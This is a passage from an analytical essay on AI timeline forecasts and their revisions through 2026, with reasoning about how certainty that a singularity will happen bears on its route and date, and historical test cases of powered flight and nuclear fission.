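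| Each doubling takes | Months to 2,000 hours | Months to 20,000 hours | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 29 | 53 | never |
| The same time | 22 | 34 | never |
| 10% less than the last | 17 | 23 | 36 |

In the bottom row, the horizon becomes infinite after 3.6 ÷ 0.1 = 36 months, much as the 1960 population curve does in 2026. Even a threshold of a million years of work gives a date before the end of 2029.

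The blogger titotal published a long criticism of the model in 2025. A main objection was that this curve fits the past data poorly and produces an early date almost regardless of the horizon it starts from. METR had also found that an ordinary exponential fitted its data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola.

In response to the criticism, Lifland and his co-authors agreed that a graph they had shared did not show a typical run of the model, and they dropped one of their arguments for accelerating growth. They kept their main argument, that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must become infinite. This is a reasonable argument about the long run, if AI gets that far, but it does not show that the acceleration has begun or that 10% per doubling is the right amount.

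METR's doubling time has roughly halved since then, as we would expect from the group's curve. But the data so far would look the same if progress had sped up only once, when companies began to use much more reinforcement learning. The group's December 2025 model lets users choose a steady or slowing trend instead of an accelerating one, and by August 2026 its developers listed the disagreement over acceleration among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons.

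### Grading the scenario

By August 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised their estimate of real progress from 65% of the scenario's pace to between 70 and 90%. The 65% figure averages over large differences between predictions. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The result also depends on the method of averaging, with 58 to 66% over categories of prediction and 75% over individual predictions.

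The score for time horizons depends on which curve counts as the prediction. Progress was 104% as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model, but only 66% as fast as in the faulty graph. Grading the group on the graph is fair because readers had seen it, but the model run is a better test of the method.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved this period to mid-2028 through mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. Applying the 65% pace to later years assumes that the scenario overestimates the speed of progress in those years by the same proportion as it did for 2025. But its later years depend on AI speeding up AI research, which had hardly begun in 2025.

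### Revisions from December 2025 to August 2026

The group's newer forecasts use a series of milestones:

- **Automated Coder (AC):** the leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all mental work. The group treats this as AGI.
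- **Artificial superintelligence (ASI):** AI is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all mental work.

The December 2025 model bases its date for AC mainly on METR's trend. It then estimates how long AI needs to acquire "research taste", the ability to choose good research directions and learn from experiments. Some inputs come from data, and the group describes the rest as intuitive guesses. The model's date for full automation of coding was about three to five years later than the earlier model's. Most of this change came from how the group modeled AI's effect on the speed of research before coding is fully automated. The group said that such improvements to the model had changed its views more than new evidence had.

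The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes newspapers for comparing the most likely year from the old forecast with the median from a new one, and for presenting Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view. The actual delay was smaller. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035.

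During 2026 the dates moved back. These are the two forecasters' medians for an Automated Coder:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | by the end of 2027 | by the end of 2027 |

The last row follows from their forecast that a SAR, which can also do the coding, will probably arrive in 2027.

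Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave several reasons for the April change. METR had added longer tasks and tested newer models, and both pointed to faster growth. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and also lowered his threshold.

In August the group added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, instead of time horizons. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no speedup. The method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the AC milestone. Uplift minus 1 must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in May 2028.

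Uplift has a clearer threshold than time horizon, but its present value is harder to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, a present uplift of 1.2 gives a date of May 2029, and 4 gives September 2027.

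METR's later, more controlled test, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave participants eight hours to make a program run faster and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because every participant had an AI, the test measures how much better the newer model is, but not how much either model helps compared with working alone.

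In August, forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weak support, because the same people chose the uncertain inputs for all three methods and knew what the other methods predicted.

### The November surprise

On 5 November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

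Five days later, Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate to infer that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model. In August, Kokotajlo had thought there was a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. Now all the authors thought one would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

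A factor of 1.7 sounds modest, but the speed-up of the researchers would have to be much larger. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows, taking progress to have doubled:

1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. If AI doubles overall progress through algorithms alone, the algorithms must be improving roughly two to three times as fast as before.
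2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of the researchers' work. Progress that is two to three times as fast then needs four to nine times as much work.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more work. Cotra's rough guess for the present is tenfold.

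Anthropic's staff report about twelvefold, which fits well. But the second step is sensitive to the assumption of equal importance. Tripling the rate of progress would take about 5 times as much work from researchers if the exponent on their work were 0.7 instead of 0.5, and about 39 times as much if it were 0.3. Cotra describes the estimate as very uncertain. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

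Lifland and colleagues used the new evidence to estimate a date in several ways. Simple extrapolations put a SAR between July 2027 and mid-2028. The researchers also took their existing model and kept only the simulated histories in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, which gave a median of February 2027. Those histories were unlikely under the model, which had just made a bad prediction. The researchers could not say with confidence why it had gone wrong, so there is little reason to trust its forecasts for the following months.

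The evidence may also be misleading. Suppose the model's 4% was a fair starting probability, and that METR would always report a large speed-up if there was one, but would also report a large speed-up 10% of the time if there wasn't. After such a report, the chance of a real speed-up would be 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.10), or about 29%. The speed-up is probably real only if METR raises false alarms less often than this or the model's 4% was too low. Both are plausible, but outsiders cannot check how often METR is mistaken while the evidence stays secret.

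Other forecasters drew more limited conclusions. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under. He warned that small differences in the rate of acceleration greatly change the date.

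### Responsive or unstable

Frequent revision can be reasonable. A forecaster who kept the same date after learning of METR's findings would deserve more criticism than one who changed it. The AI Futures Project publishes its old dates next to its new ones and explains most of the changes, which few earlier forecasters did.

The direction of the revisions is more worrying. Someone who uses evidence well should not be able to predict which way their next revision will go, because if they could, they should already have made it. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved later in steps during 2025, from 2027 to the end of 2030, and then his dates moved earlier three times in a row in 2026. Such runs can happen by chance, but they can also mean that a forecaster is reacting too slowly each time. Mowshowitz thought people should have made many of the November updates months earlier.

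The November change and most of the April change came from new evidence. The December 2025 change came mostly from rebuilding the model, which moved the forecast date several years later using the same facts about the world. The stated range of a single model does not include this instability in the method.

Lifland's medians have also moved more than Kokotajlo's. Every median that Kokotajlo gave between November 2020 and January 2026 fell between 2027 and the end of 2030, although the earliest was for a "point of no return" instead of AGI. Lifland's median for AGI was 2060 in 2021, 2031 in April 2025 and 2035 in January 2026. In August 2026 Lifland gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. A range that wide allows for large revisions, but by November he thought the harder SAR milestone more likely than not in 2027.

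That forecast can soon be tested, but it assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially. If companies or governments do slow it and no SAR appears in 2027, the outcome will not show whether the forecast was wrong.

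## What certainty that it will happen implies about how

Forecasts based on time horizons assume that the singularity will come through machine learning, because they extend the record of AI systems built that way. Vinge's first published prediction of a singularity assumed no particular route. He was surer that people would create greater-than-human intelligence than he was of how they would do it. That position is coherent, because being certain that something will happen should not by itself make anyone surer of how it will happen, though the evidence behind that certainty sometimes should.

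### Vinge's claim of 1983

Vinge's prediction appeared in *Omni* in January 1983, and in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* he calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". Fisher and Severini quote him as writing that the process that would bring the Singularity about "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important". He was much firmer about the result. The passage in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction begins "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own" and does not qualify this with "probably". The only exception it mentions is for novelists, who could set an intelligible story more than a century ahead if they put a nuclear war in between.

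Fisher and Severini read this as a claim that the singularity is inevitable, and contrast it with Bostrom's weaker version from 2009. Bostrom's version holds only if present trends in technology continue and superintelligence is technically possible. He thought both conditions were likely to hold, but that nobody could guarantee either.

"Not important" could mean that the choice of method doesn't affect whether the event happens, because if one method fails another will work. Vinge made this argument openly in 1993. He listed four means of creating greater-than-human intelligence and called their number another reason for confidence:

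- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users;
- interfaces so close that the people using them become superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvements to the human intellect.

It could also mean that the method makes no difference to what happens afterwards. This is a much bolder claim, and Vinge's 1993 essay goes against it. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than building pure AI, but worried that it would create "a rather sinister elite", because people evolved to treat competition as deadly. He thought a mind built from nothing might be more benign. He also wrote that people are free to set the initial conditions, though they may not know which ones are right. If the initial conditions affect the result, the method matters. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September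 2005* (2005), Vinge went through the possible paths one by one and asked how long the transition would take.

### Several routes to one event

Let E be the event that a singularity happens this century, and suppose that any one of several routes would be enough to cause it. If a route succeeds, E has happened, so the chance of "this route succeeds and E happens" is just the chance that the route succeeds. The definition of conditional probability then gives

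P(route | E) = P(route)/P(E)

Learning that E will happen therefore divides every route's probability by the same number. In two invented cases, E has three independent routes and fails only if all three fail. In the first case, the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02, so E is 98% likely. In the second, it is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.50, so E is about 50% likely.

| | Case 1, at first | Case 1, after learning E | Case 2, at first | Case 2, after learning E |
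|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Route B | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Route C | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Event E | 0.98 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

Someone in the first case is already almost certain of the event, so they learn almost nothing about the routes by becoming fully certain. Someone in the second case learns a lot, because every route becomes twice as likely. But in both cases A stays one and a half times as likely as B, so a government that could prepare for only one route would have no more reason to choose A than before.

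The columns add up to more than 1 because more than one route can succeed.

The formula also shows that Vinge's position was consistent. Four independent routes with a 62% chance each make the event 98% likely, and so do ten independent routes with a 32% chance each. With ten routes, a forecaster can be nearly certain of the event while thinking that each individual route will probably fail.

The weak point is the assumption that the routes are independent. Vinge noted that the first three of his four routes all depend on better computer hardware. Suppose there is an 80% chance that hardware improves enough. If it does, each of the three has a 60% chance of success, and if it doesn't, all three fail. Each route's overall chance is then 48%. If the routes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 86%. Because they rely on the same hardware, it is only 75%, and adding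 more routes that need that hardware could never raise it above 80%. So a long list of routes is a good reason for confidence only if they would fail for different reasons. On Vinge's list, only the biological route would clearly fail for a different reason from the others.

### Where the confidence came from

People become confident from evidence that a singularity will happen, and that evidence can change the relative odds of the different routes to it, even though the fact alone that it will happen can't.

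Suppose two forecasters, Anna and Ben, start with the same opinions about which route will lead to a singularity first. Anna studies a long record of accelerating growth and judges it 13.5 times as likely if a singularity is coming, by whatever route, as if none is coming. Ben studies machine learning experiments and judges their results 26 times as likely if machine learning will lead to a singularity first as they would be otherwise.

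| Which route gets there first | Both at the start | Anna, after the growth record | Ben, after the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 20% | 45% | 86.7% |
| Brain emulation | 10% | 22.5% | 1.7% |
| Enhanced human minds | 10% | 22.5% | 1.7% |
| None, because it never happens | 60% | 10% | 10% |

Anna and Ben are now both 90% sure that a singularity will happen. Anna still thinks machine learning is twice as likely as brain emulation, while Ben thinks it is about fifty times as likely. A journalist who knew only how sure they were of the event couldn't tell their views apart.

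We could tell which kind of forecaster someone is by asking how far their confidence in a singularity would fall if their favourite route turned out to be impossible. Anna's would fall from 90% to 82%, and Ben's to 25%. Someone whose confidence would barely change may have good reasons for expecting a singularity, but those reasons are little help in predicting what form it would take.

Many of the well-known arguments are like Anna's. Records of population and world output contain nothing about brains or computers. Kurzweil argues that each technology takes over when the previous one stalls, but his argument doesn't identify the next one. Vinge's hardware trend falls in between, since it favours the three computer routes over biology but doesn't help to choose among the three. METR's measurements are like Ben's evidence, because they record how well one kind of system does its work. Good's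 argument for an intelligence explosion also describes a mechanism, but that mechanism starts only after somebody has built the first ultraintelligent machine. The argument is evidence about speed and doesn't show how people will build that machine.

The route matters to the rest of the form only if different routes have different effects. Suppose a takeoff lasting less than a year has a 40% chance if machine learning is the first to produce a singularity, and a 10% chance on either of the other routes. Assuming a singularity happens, Anna should give such a takeoff a 25% chance and Ben 39%. If the chance were the same on every route, Anna and Ben would agree about the takeoff, and Vinge would have been right that the process was unimportant, at least for that question.

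### What a date adds

Everyone is certain to die, but a doctor can't infer anything about the cause of a death from that. The doctor can infer quite a lot from the person's age, since accidents cause a large share of deaths at 20 and a small share at 90. The date of a singularity would similarly be evidence of how it happened.

Suppose machine learning and brain emulation are equally likely to produce the singularity first, but machine learning is much further along. In this table of invented numbers, the middle columns give the chance that the singularity arrives in each period if it comes by each route, and the last column is calculated from them using Bayes' rule.

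| A singularity happens | If machine learning is first | If brain emulation is first | Chance that machine learning was first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2035 | 60% | 5% | 92% |
| 2035 to 2060 | 30% | 35% | 46% |
| After 2060 | 10% | 60% | 14% |

If we learn only that a singularity will happen, the probability that it will come from machine learning stays at 50%. If we learn that it will happen before 2035, that probability rises to 92%, because brain emulation is very unlikely to be ready by then. A late date favours emulation, since machine learning would probably have succeeded by then if it was going to succeed at all.

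A confident early date is therefore partly a claim about how the singularity will happen. Someone who expects AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027 has in effect ruled out every route that has barely begun. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 also limited the routes, though to a lesser extent. It left little time for genetic changes to human intelligence, because children born with those changes would have had to grow up first. A forecaster who predicts 2030 but claims to have no opinion about the route has probably not thought through what that date requires.

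The middle columns are the hardest to fill in, because a forecaster has to estimate how far each route has progressed and how much work remains, and nobody has a good measure of either.

### Knowing the winner but not the moves

In chess, people can sometimes predict the result of a game better than the moves that lead to it. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines the world champion Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, and his guess at either man's next move would be the best move he could find himself. Yet he confidently expects Kasparov to win. Similarly, a passenger in a strange city can't predict each turn a friend will take while driving but can be confident that the friend will get them to the airport.

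*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on this state of mind, sharpens the point by comparing Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. In every position, you write down how likely you think each of Deep Blue's possible moves is, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using your probabilities. You have the same expectations about either program's next move, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. When a move you thought unlikely comes from Deep Blue, it has probably found something you missed, but when it comes from RandomBlue, it is probably a blunder. Your forecast of the result depends on knowing that Deep Blue chooses moves in order to win, which isn't included in the move probabilities.

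*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than humans. We may still be able to predict what those actions will achieve. *Vingean uncertainty* explains that as a program becomes more intelligent, we become less confident about its exact actions but more confident about the outcome.

But the fewer ways there are to win, the more you can infer about the moves from the result. Two people who have mastered noughts and crosses can easily predict each other's good moves. If a chess position contains only one winning move and you can see it, being sure that Kasparov will win means being sure what he will play. Likewise, if only one route to a singularity can work and we know which one, being sure that it will happen means being sure how.

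Yudkowsky's confidence in Kasparov also has foundations that a singularity forecast lacks. He knows what Kasparov wants on the chessboard, and the rules guarantee that winning positions exist. As a commenter on the essay pointed out, Kasparov also had a long record of beating grandmasters. A singularity has no such track record behind it, and it may not be possible at all.

It isn't obvious what would play Kasparov's role in bringing about a singularity. The best candidate is competition, which Vinge proposed in 1993. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a government which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He concluded that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". Competition would make the outcome predictable, as Kasparov's skill does, because competitors try whatever looks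 promising and drop what fails. An observer wouldn't need to know which method they will end up with. This is a serious argument, but it is conditional and doesn't establish that a singularity is possible. Competitors also want profit and power rather than a singularity, and they might get both from systems that stop short of one. They could also agree to slow down, though Vinge doubted that such an agreement would hold.

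Some outcomes are predictable even though no intelligence produces them. Another commenter gave the example of pinball, in which the ball ends up in the hole at the bottom although nobody can calculate its path. AI Impacts has calculated that the uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with every bounce, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom has grown as large as the disks the ball is bouncing off. The ball still reaches the bottom because the table slopes. The commenter who brought up Kasparov's record also compared him to a thermostat, which holds a room at 20°C even if nobody can say when the heating will come on.

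Anyone who doubts these predictions can check the slope of the table or test the thermostat. Singularity forecasters rely on trends and an argument about competition, but no one has observed either lead to a singularity.

The chess example is also less useful for predicting what a superintelligence would do once it existed, because a chessboard is small and fully visible. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes the view of two critics, Anderson and Lawrence, that the complexity of the real world limits how far ahead anything can predict, and therefore how much intelligence can achieve. If they are right, a superintelligence would win at chess every time but might often fail to achieve its goal in a war or an economy, so we should be less sure of the outcome there even if we knew that goal.

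### Inventions that several people made

Another argument for being surer of the result than of the path comes from the history of invention. Kelly (2010), in *What Technology Wants*, describes how the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for inventions and discoveries that more than one person had made independently between 1420 and 1901. Their 1922 paper, "Are Inventions Inevitable?", lists 148 cases, according to Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed*. Five men had a claim to the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have been the first to run a railway on electricity. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

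(Roughly) Daily quotes the writer Brian Potter on several later examples. Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office a few hours before Elisha Gray, his rival for the telephone. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959, and Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle each invented the jet engine in the 1930s. Kelly's essay *Progression of the Inevitable* cites two historians' count of 23 people who invented incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison.

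These cases are strong evidence that individual inventors rarely matter much. If Bell had given up in 1875, people would still have had telephones soon afterwards. By the same reasoning, if one AI company closed tomorrow, its rivals would probably make most of the discoveries it would have made.

Simultaneous inventions are weaker evidence that an invention was bound to happen. Kelly admits that proving it convincingly would require rerunning history and getting the same result. Rival inventors are a poor substitute for a second run because they read the same journals, buy the same parts and hope to sell to the same customers. A war or a ban that stopped Bell might well have stopped Gray too.

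The list also leaves out inventions that nobody made. Suppose each possible invention attracts an average of one successful inventor in a given century, and that the number varies at random (following a Poisson distribution). Then 26% of possible inventions have two or more inventors, 37% have exactly one and 37% have none. Historians can study only the inventions that somebody made, and 42% of those would have two or more inventors. That would look like strong evidence that inventions are inevitable, even though more than a third of the possible ones never appeared that century. The list leaves out impossible inventions as well. Many people have independently tried to build perpetual motion machines, so a large number of independent attempts doesn't show that an invention is possible.

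In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton wrote, more carefully, that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. AI research clearly has the attention, but nobody can tell whether the necessary knowledge is complete until someone succeeds, which is a version of Popper's point about knowledge that does not exist yet. The wait can also be long. In 1935, the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan calculated that the important inventions in his sample took an average of 176 years to get from the first idea to the first working machine or patent.

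Multiple invention is also evidence about form, and it doesn't support the view that the process is unpredictable. Von Ohain and Whittle had never worked together, yet both built jet engines. Kilby used germanium and Noyce silicon, but both put a whole circuit on one piece of semiconductor. Inventors with the same materials tend to arrive at the same broad design and differ in the details. In Ogburn and Thomas's example, the electric railway seemed inevitable because railways and electric motors already existed, and anyone who knew about those could also have guessed roughly what it would look like. Anyone with good reason to call superhuman AI inevitable on these grounds can list its ingredients, and should therefore be able to say something about the route.

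### How much anyone can say about the form

In 1983 Vinge thought the world after a singularity would be far beyond our understanding. Bostrom replied in his 1998 comment that this claim, Unpredictability, is very strong because it rules out knowing much about that world. One reliable prediction would refute it.

Bostrom suggested several possible predictions besides the one about spreading into space. If many independent agents compete after the singularity, we should be able to use economics to predict parts of their behaviour. If a single superintelligence dominates, its values will shape the world, because it will have the technology to get what it wants. Its creators will choose those values unless they make a serious mistake. So a forecaster could list the values that influential people are likely to hold when someone builds the first superintelligence, and expect the world to settle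 into the state that best satisfies one of them. He called this the track hypothesis, since history would run along one of a few tracks to its end.

The track hypothesis looks much less promising now. Bostrom treated a superintelligence with unintended values as an accident that careful builders would avoid, but many researchers today regard giving an AI system the intended values as an unsolved problem. If builders can't reliably choose the values, knowing what they want doesn't narrow down the future much. Bostrom also acknowledged that even someone who knew which value would win might not be able to work out what arrangement of matter best satisfies it, or imagine what living in it would feel like.

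Michael Nielsen, a physicist who commented in the same discussion, gave examples that have held up better. He noted that a prediction only has to show that some futures are more likely than others, without being certain. One way is to rule things out. Signals almost certainly can't travel faster than light, however clever the sender is. In 1982 physicists proved, from facts known since the 1920s, that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Computer scientists have proved that some problems have no efficient solution on any ordinary or quantum computer. A superintelligence that can't measure more finely than an atom also can't predict the thirteenth bounce in the pinball calculation. These are predictions about a world with superintelligence, but we can't work out from them how anyone would live there.

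Bostrom also objected on practical grounds that if we were convinced that nothing about the world after a singularity can be known, we would have no reason to try to make it go well, since we couldn't tell which actions would help. This is a good reason to hope that Unpredictability is false, but not evidence that it is. The objection is also slightly weaker than it seems, because someone who thinks everything beyond the singularity is unknowable can still have a reason to delay it, if they would rather have more years of a world they understand.

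Hanson complained that Vinge had claimed too little. During the 1998 discussion, Vinge reduced his view to the claims that superhuman intelligence is a plausible eventuality if technical progress continues for a while, and that it would bring forms of progress harder to understand than those of the past. He added that the form of the world afterwards is "not at all specified or restricted". Hanson replied that "singularity" then seemed to mean only that big changes will come when we get superhumans. Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon this would happen and how fast the changes would be, but he did not include them in the concept and, Hanson said, was unwilling to defend them.

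Hanson was right about those two points. "Plausible eventuality" is so weak that Vinge could say superhuman intelligence had been plausible even if it never arrived. But elsewhere Vinge made claims that can be tested even though they don't specify what form the singularity would take. In a 1995 interview with Kevin Kelly, reprinted as Wired's *Singular Visionary* (2010), he said that within 50 years either the singularity will have happened or we will have learned in detail why it can't. If 2045 comes with no singularity and no such explanation, he will have been wrong. He also named signs to look for on the way, such as lasting unemployment caused by technology, in which displaced workers do not simply move to other industries.

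Vinge later softened his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. In the 1993 essay he had compared the gap between them and us to the gap between a human mind and a dog's. Hanson objected that animals fail to understand us because they can hardly think abstractly, whereas people can, and can also work in groups that understand more than any member does. Vinge answered that his intuition still favoured the stronger claim, but that over the previous five or ten years he had found views like Hanson's increasingly plausible. He could imagine a superhuman much like a person at the top level, with extraordinarily good intuition supplied by a vast system underneath. He also said that if the takeoff is soft, speculating about what superhumans will be like is a matter of life and death. That is hard to reconcile with his 1983 statement that the process was not important, because whether the takeoff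 is soft is part of the process.

A defender of Vinge could still say that knowing an event will happen is useful even if its form is unknown. People write wills without knowing what they will die of. Likewise, a government that expects a singularity by some route can hire people who understand the technology and decide in advance who has authority in an emergency. But it needs evidence about the route to decide whether to pay for controls on advanced computer chips, which could slow machine learning but would do almost nothing about genetic enhancement.

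## Flight, fission, fusion and computer chess as test cases

Long before anyone flew an aeroplane or split a uranium atom, scientists and engineers argued about whether these things were possible, and when and how they would happen. Their letters, lectures and patents show what they believed at the time, and similar records exist for fusion power and computer chess. In all four cases, some people were confident early on that the event would happen, so we can check how much they also knew about its date and form.

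### Powered flight

In 1809 Sir George Cayley, an English baronet who studied flight for decades, wrote in *On Aerial Navigation* that he was "perfectly confident" that human flight would "soon" come into general use. He expected aircraft to carry families and their goods at 20 to 100 miles an hour. He thought they lacked only a "first mover", meaning an engine with enough power for its weight.

The aeroplane that Cayley expected "soon" took 94 years, but he predicted its form much more accurately. His designs had fixed, curved wings for lift, a separate means of propulsion, and a tail for stability, as most aeroplanes still do. He also considered an engine that would burn gas under a piston.

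He was less right about what was missing. Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, also concentrated on power. His unmanned steam-driven models flew more than half a mile in 1896, and his full-size machine of 1903 had a 52-horsepower engine, but its pilot had little means of keeping it level. Wilbur and Orville Wright flew that year with about 12 horsepower. Wilbur had written to the engineer Octave Chanute that flight chiefly required "skill rather than machinery" (*Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, 1900). The German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal had steered by shifting his weight, and died in a crash in 1896. The Wrights twisted the wings instead, which let them control a much larger machine.

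In August 1901 Wilbur Wright was one of the best-informed people in the world on flight. He and his brother Orville had just broken the distance record for gliding, with a glide of 389 feet, but their glider produced much less lift than they had calculated. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes Wilbur's own account of his prediction at the time that people would fly one day, but not within the brothers' lifetime. In a speech in Paris in November 1908, quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*, he recalled having said fifty years. Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand.

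If Wilbur did say fifty years, he was wrong by about 48, because he could not have allowed for what the brothers learned that autumn. They built a small wind tunnel, tested more than 200 wing shapes, and found that the published tables of air pressure were unreliable. Their 1902 glider, built from their own figures, was about twice as efficient as any earlier one. On 17 December 1903 they flew with an engine.

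Wilbur said in the Paris speech that his mistake had made him avoid all predictions since, but he had defended one that January, in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1908). Two years earlier, French aviators had predicted that they would surpass the Wrights within three months, and they had not. Wilbur held to his own forecast that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem independently. Twelve days after the letter, Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit in France, and in July 1909 Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel. Wilbur could have replied that the French learned to control an aeroplane properly only after he showed them how in August 1908, so it is hard to say whether this forecast failed too.

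People who knew less about flight were also more dismissive. After Langley's machine fell into the Potomac River, the *New York Times* published an editorial called *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* on 9 October 1903. It supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and concluded that mathematicians and mechanics might manage it in one to ten million years. The Wrights flew 69 days later, according to IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years*. The editorial was sarcastic, so the figure is not a serious estimate, but its writer clearly thought flight too remote to be worth the effort, even though Langley's models had already flown. The magazine article *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome* argued instead that nobody should expect every test of a new flying machine to succeed. Wilbur was not discouraged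 either. He wrote that October that Langley had failed and that it was now "our turn to throw" (*Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, 1903).

The astronomer Simon Newcomb made a more careful argument. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quotes his claim that no possible combination of known substances, machines and forces could make a practicable machine for flying long distances. *They Wouldn't Believe* partly attributes Americans' doubts about the first reports of the Wrights' success to an article Newcomb published on 22 October 1903. The word "known" left room for new discoveries, but the Wrights used wood, cloth and a petrol engine, and needed no new substance or force.

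Many collections of bad predictions, including Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation*, quote Lord Kelvin as saying in 1895 that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible. The quotation has no known source.

Birds were the best evidence that flight was possible. In a legal deposition reproduced in Smithsonian's *The Flight Forebears*, Wilbur Wright explained that people used flying as their standard example of the impossible, and that he and Orville came to doubt this because thousands of very different creatures fly. But nobody could tell from birds when people would fly, and birds were a poor guide to how, since inventors who copied their flapping wings failed.

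### Nuclear fission

Physicists realised soon after the discovery of radioactivity in 1896 that atoms contain enormous amounts of energy. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, collected four decades of opinion on whether anyone would ever put it to use. These are some of the views they found:

| | Year | View |
|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Vernadsky, mineralogist | 1922 | Inevitable, perhaps soon and perhaps after a century |
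| J. B. S. Haldane, biochemist | 1924 | Likely eventually, but only after travel to the Moon |
| Albert Einstein, physicist | 1934 | Attempts are fruitless |
| Lev Landau, physicist | 1934 | Possible if neutrons can set off a reaction that releases more neutrons |
| Niels Bohr, physicist | 1936 | The goal seems more remote as knowledge advances |

Vernadsky was certain that nuclear power would come and admitted that he did not know when, which was sensible given what he knew. Haldane got the order wrong, since the first reactor ran 27 years before anyone walked on the Moon. Bohr, one of the world's leading nuclear physicists, was becoming more pessimistic less than three years before the discovery that made nuclear power possible.

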